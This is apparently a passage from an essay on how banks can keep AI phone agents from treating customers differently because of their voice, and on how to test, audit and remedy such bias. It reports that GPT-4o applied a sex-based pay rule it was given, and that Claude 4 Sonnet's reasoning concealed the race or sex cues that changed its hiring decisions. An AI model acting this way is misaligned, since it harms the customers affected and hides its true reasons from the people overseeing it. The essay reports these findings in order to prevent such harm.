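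Two other defaults would help a refused customer. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can seek help elsewhere. It also shouldn't deceive them in ways that could cause real harm. An operator could therefore tell Claude to keep its fraud rules private, but couldn't tell it to invent a credit problem, as Citibank's employees did.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) plays a similar role for its models, including those that other firms build on. The blogger thezvi reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version included a rule headed "Uphold fairness". The October 2025 version's goals include preventing serious harm to users or others and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Those goals are too general to settle whether a model should follow a bank's rule about unusual voices.

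These documents describe what developers intend, and a model may behave differently. When He and colleagues told GPT-4o to offer male job candidates at least $80,000 and female candidates at least $50,000, it applied the rule correctly to 97.7% of the voices, although it would not name a speaker's sex when asked directly. Newer models may refuse, and a bank can test this by putting a discriminatory rule into a test copy of its agent. Whatever the result, the bank should control who can edit the prompt and keep every version, because the law will hold the bank responsible for the prompt it wrote.

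### Checking again and recording true reasons

Later changes can undo a bank's fix without anyone at the bank noticing. A vendor may replace the model, a manager may add a fraud warning to the prompt, or an engineer may restore the customer's title so that the agent can greet her politely. The bank should ask vendors to announce model changes in advance, and keep the old version running until the new one has passed the paired-call test. Running a smaller set of pairs every night could catch a large change between full tests.

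The record of each call should contain the true reason for any extra check, hold or refusal, and the model shouldn't supply that reason. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of models that made biased hiring decisions and found no mention of race or sex. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. The model's reasoning didn't acknowledge either trait in any of these cases.

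Code, rather than the agent, can record the reason for an extra check, choosing from a short list such as "wrong postcode", "code not entered" or "request on the high-risk list". The bank can also prevent the agent from ordering an extra check unless one of those reasons applies. An agent that reacted to a deep voice then couldn't act on that reaction through the bank's tools. But it also couldn't respond to a warning sign nobody thought to list. The bank could let it send such calls to a reviewer, who would read the transcript without seeing the customer's name or hearing the call.

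### Reaching a person and undoing the harm

A customer whom the agent refuses needs to reach someone who can check her identity another way and has the authority to release a hold. If the bank checks everyone who makes a risky request, the earlier figures imply 4,995 wrongful refusals per million calls. Correcting them at ten minutes each would take about 830 hours of staff time, and if the bank doesn't budget for that time, its customers are left to deal with the errors.

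Once the customer has proved who she is, the bank should:

- release the payment or card at once
- tell her the true reason for the hold
- delete or correct any note that suggests fraud
- withdraw the failed call from her risk score, including any copy that a vendor holds
- repay costs such as call charges or a missed-payment fee
- add the call to its tests, with her permission and with invented details in place of hers.

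It should then look for other customers affected by the same fault. Miss A got her money back because she complained, but a customer who believes she simply failed security probably won't complain.

### How the cue comes back

A transcript-only agent may transfer Mrs Nowak to a colleague who can hear her voice and see "Mrs" on the screen. If the colleague then blocks her account, the old problem has only moved to later in the call. Staff need the same rule as the agent, and the transfer screen should show which checks she has passed but not the agent's impressions of her. Paired test calls should continue past the transfer, and staff should know that the bank runs them but not which calls are tests.

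If an outside vendor's software compares a customer's voice with her record, its risk score can bring the voice cue back even if the agent never hears her. The agent will then truthfully log a high risk score as the reason for the extra check. The bank should ask the vendor for a list of the score's inputs and have it switch off estimates of age, sex and accent. If the vendor won't disclose them, the bank can send it pairs of calls that differ only in the voice and check whether the score changes.

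The cue can also return through the records used to train the next fraud model. In the million-call example, the software wrongly flags 26,973 genuine calls. Suppose staff record 1% of them, about 270, as attempted fraud because the caller sounded wrong, as TD's staff did with Sam. If the bank also identifies all 1,000 real impostors, a voice mismatch will appear in 61% of its recorded fraud cases instead of 50%, and the mismatch's apparent likelihood ratio will rise from 18.5 to about 23. A model trained on those records will give the cue more weight and flag more genuine customers, some of whom staff will again record as fraudsters. To prevent this, the bank should record a call as fraud only when something other than the voice confirms it, such as the customer saying that she never rang.
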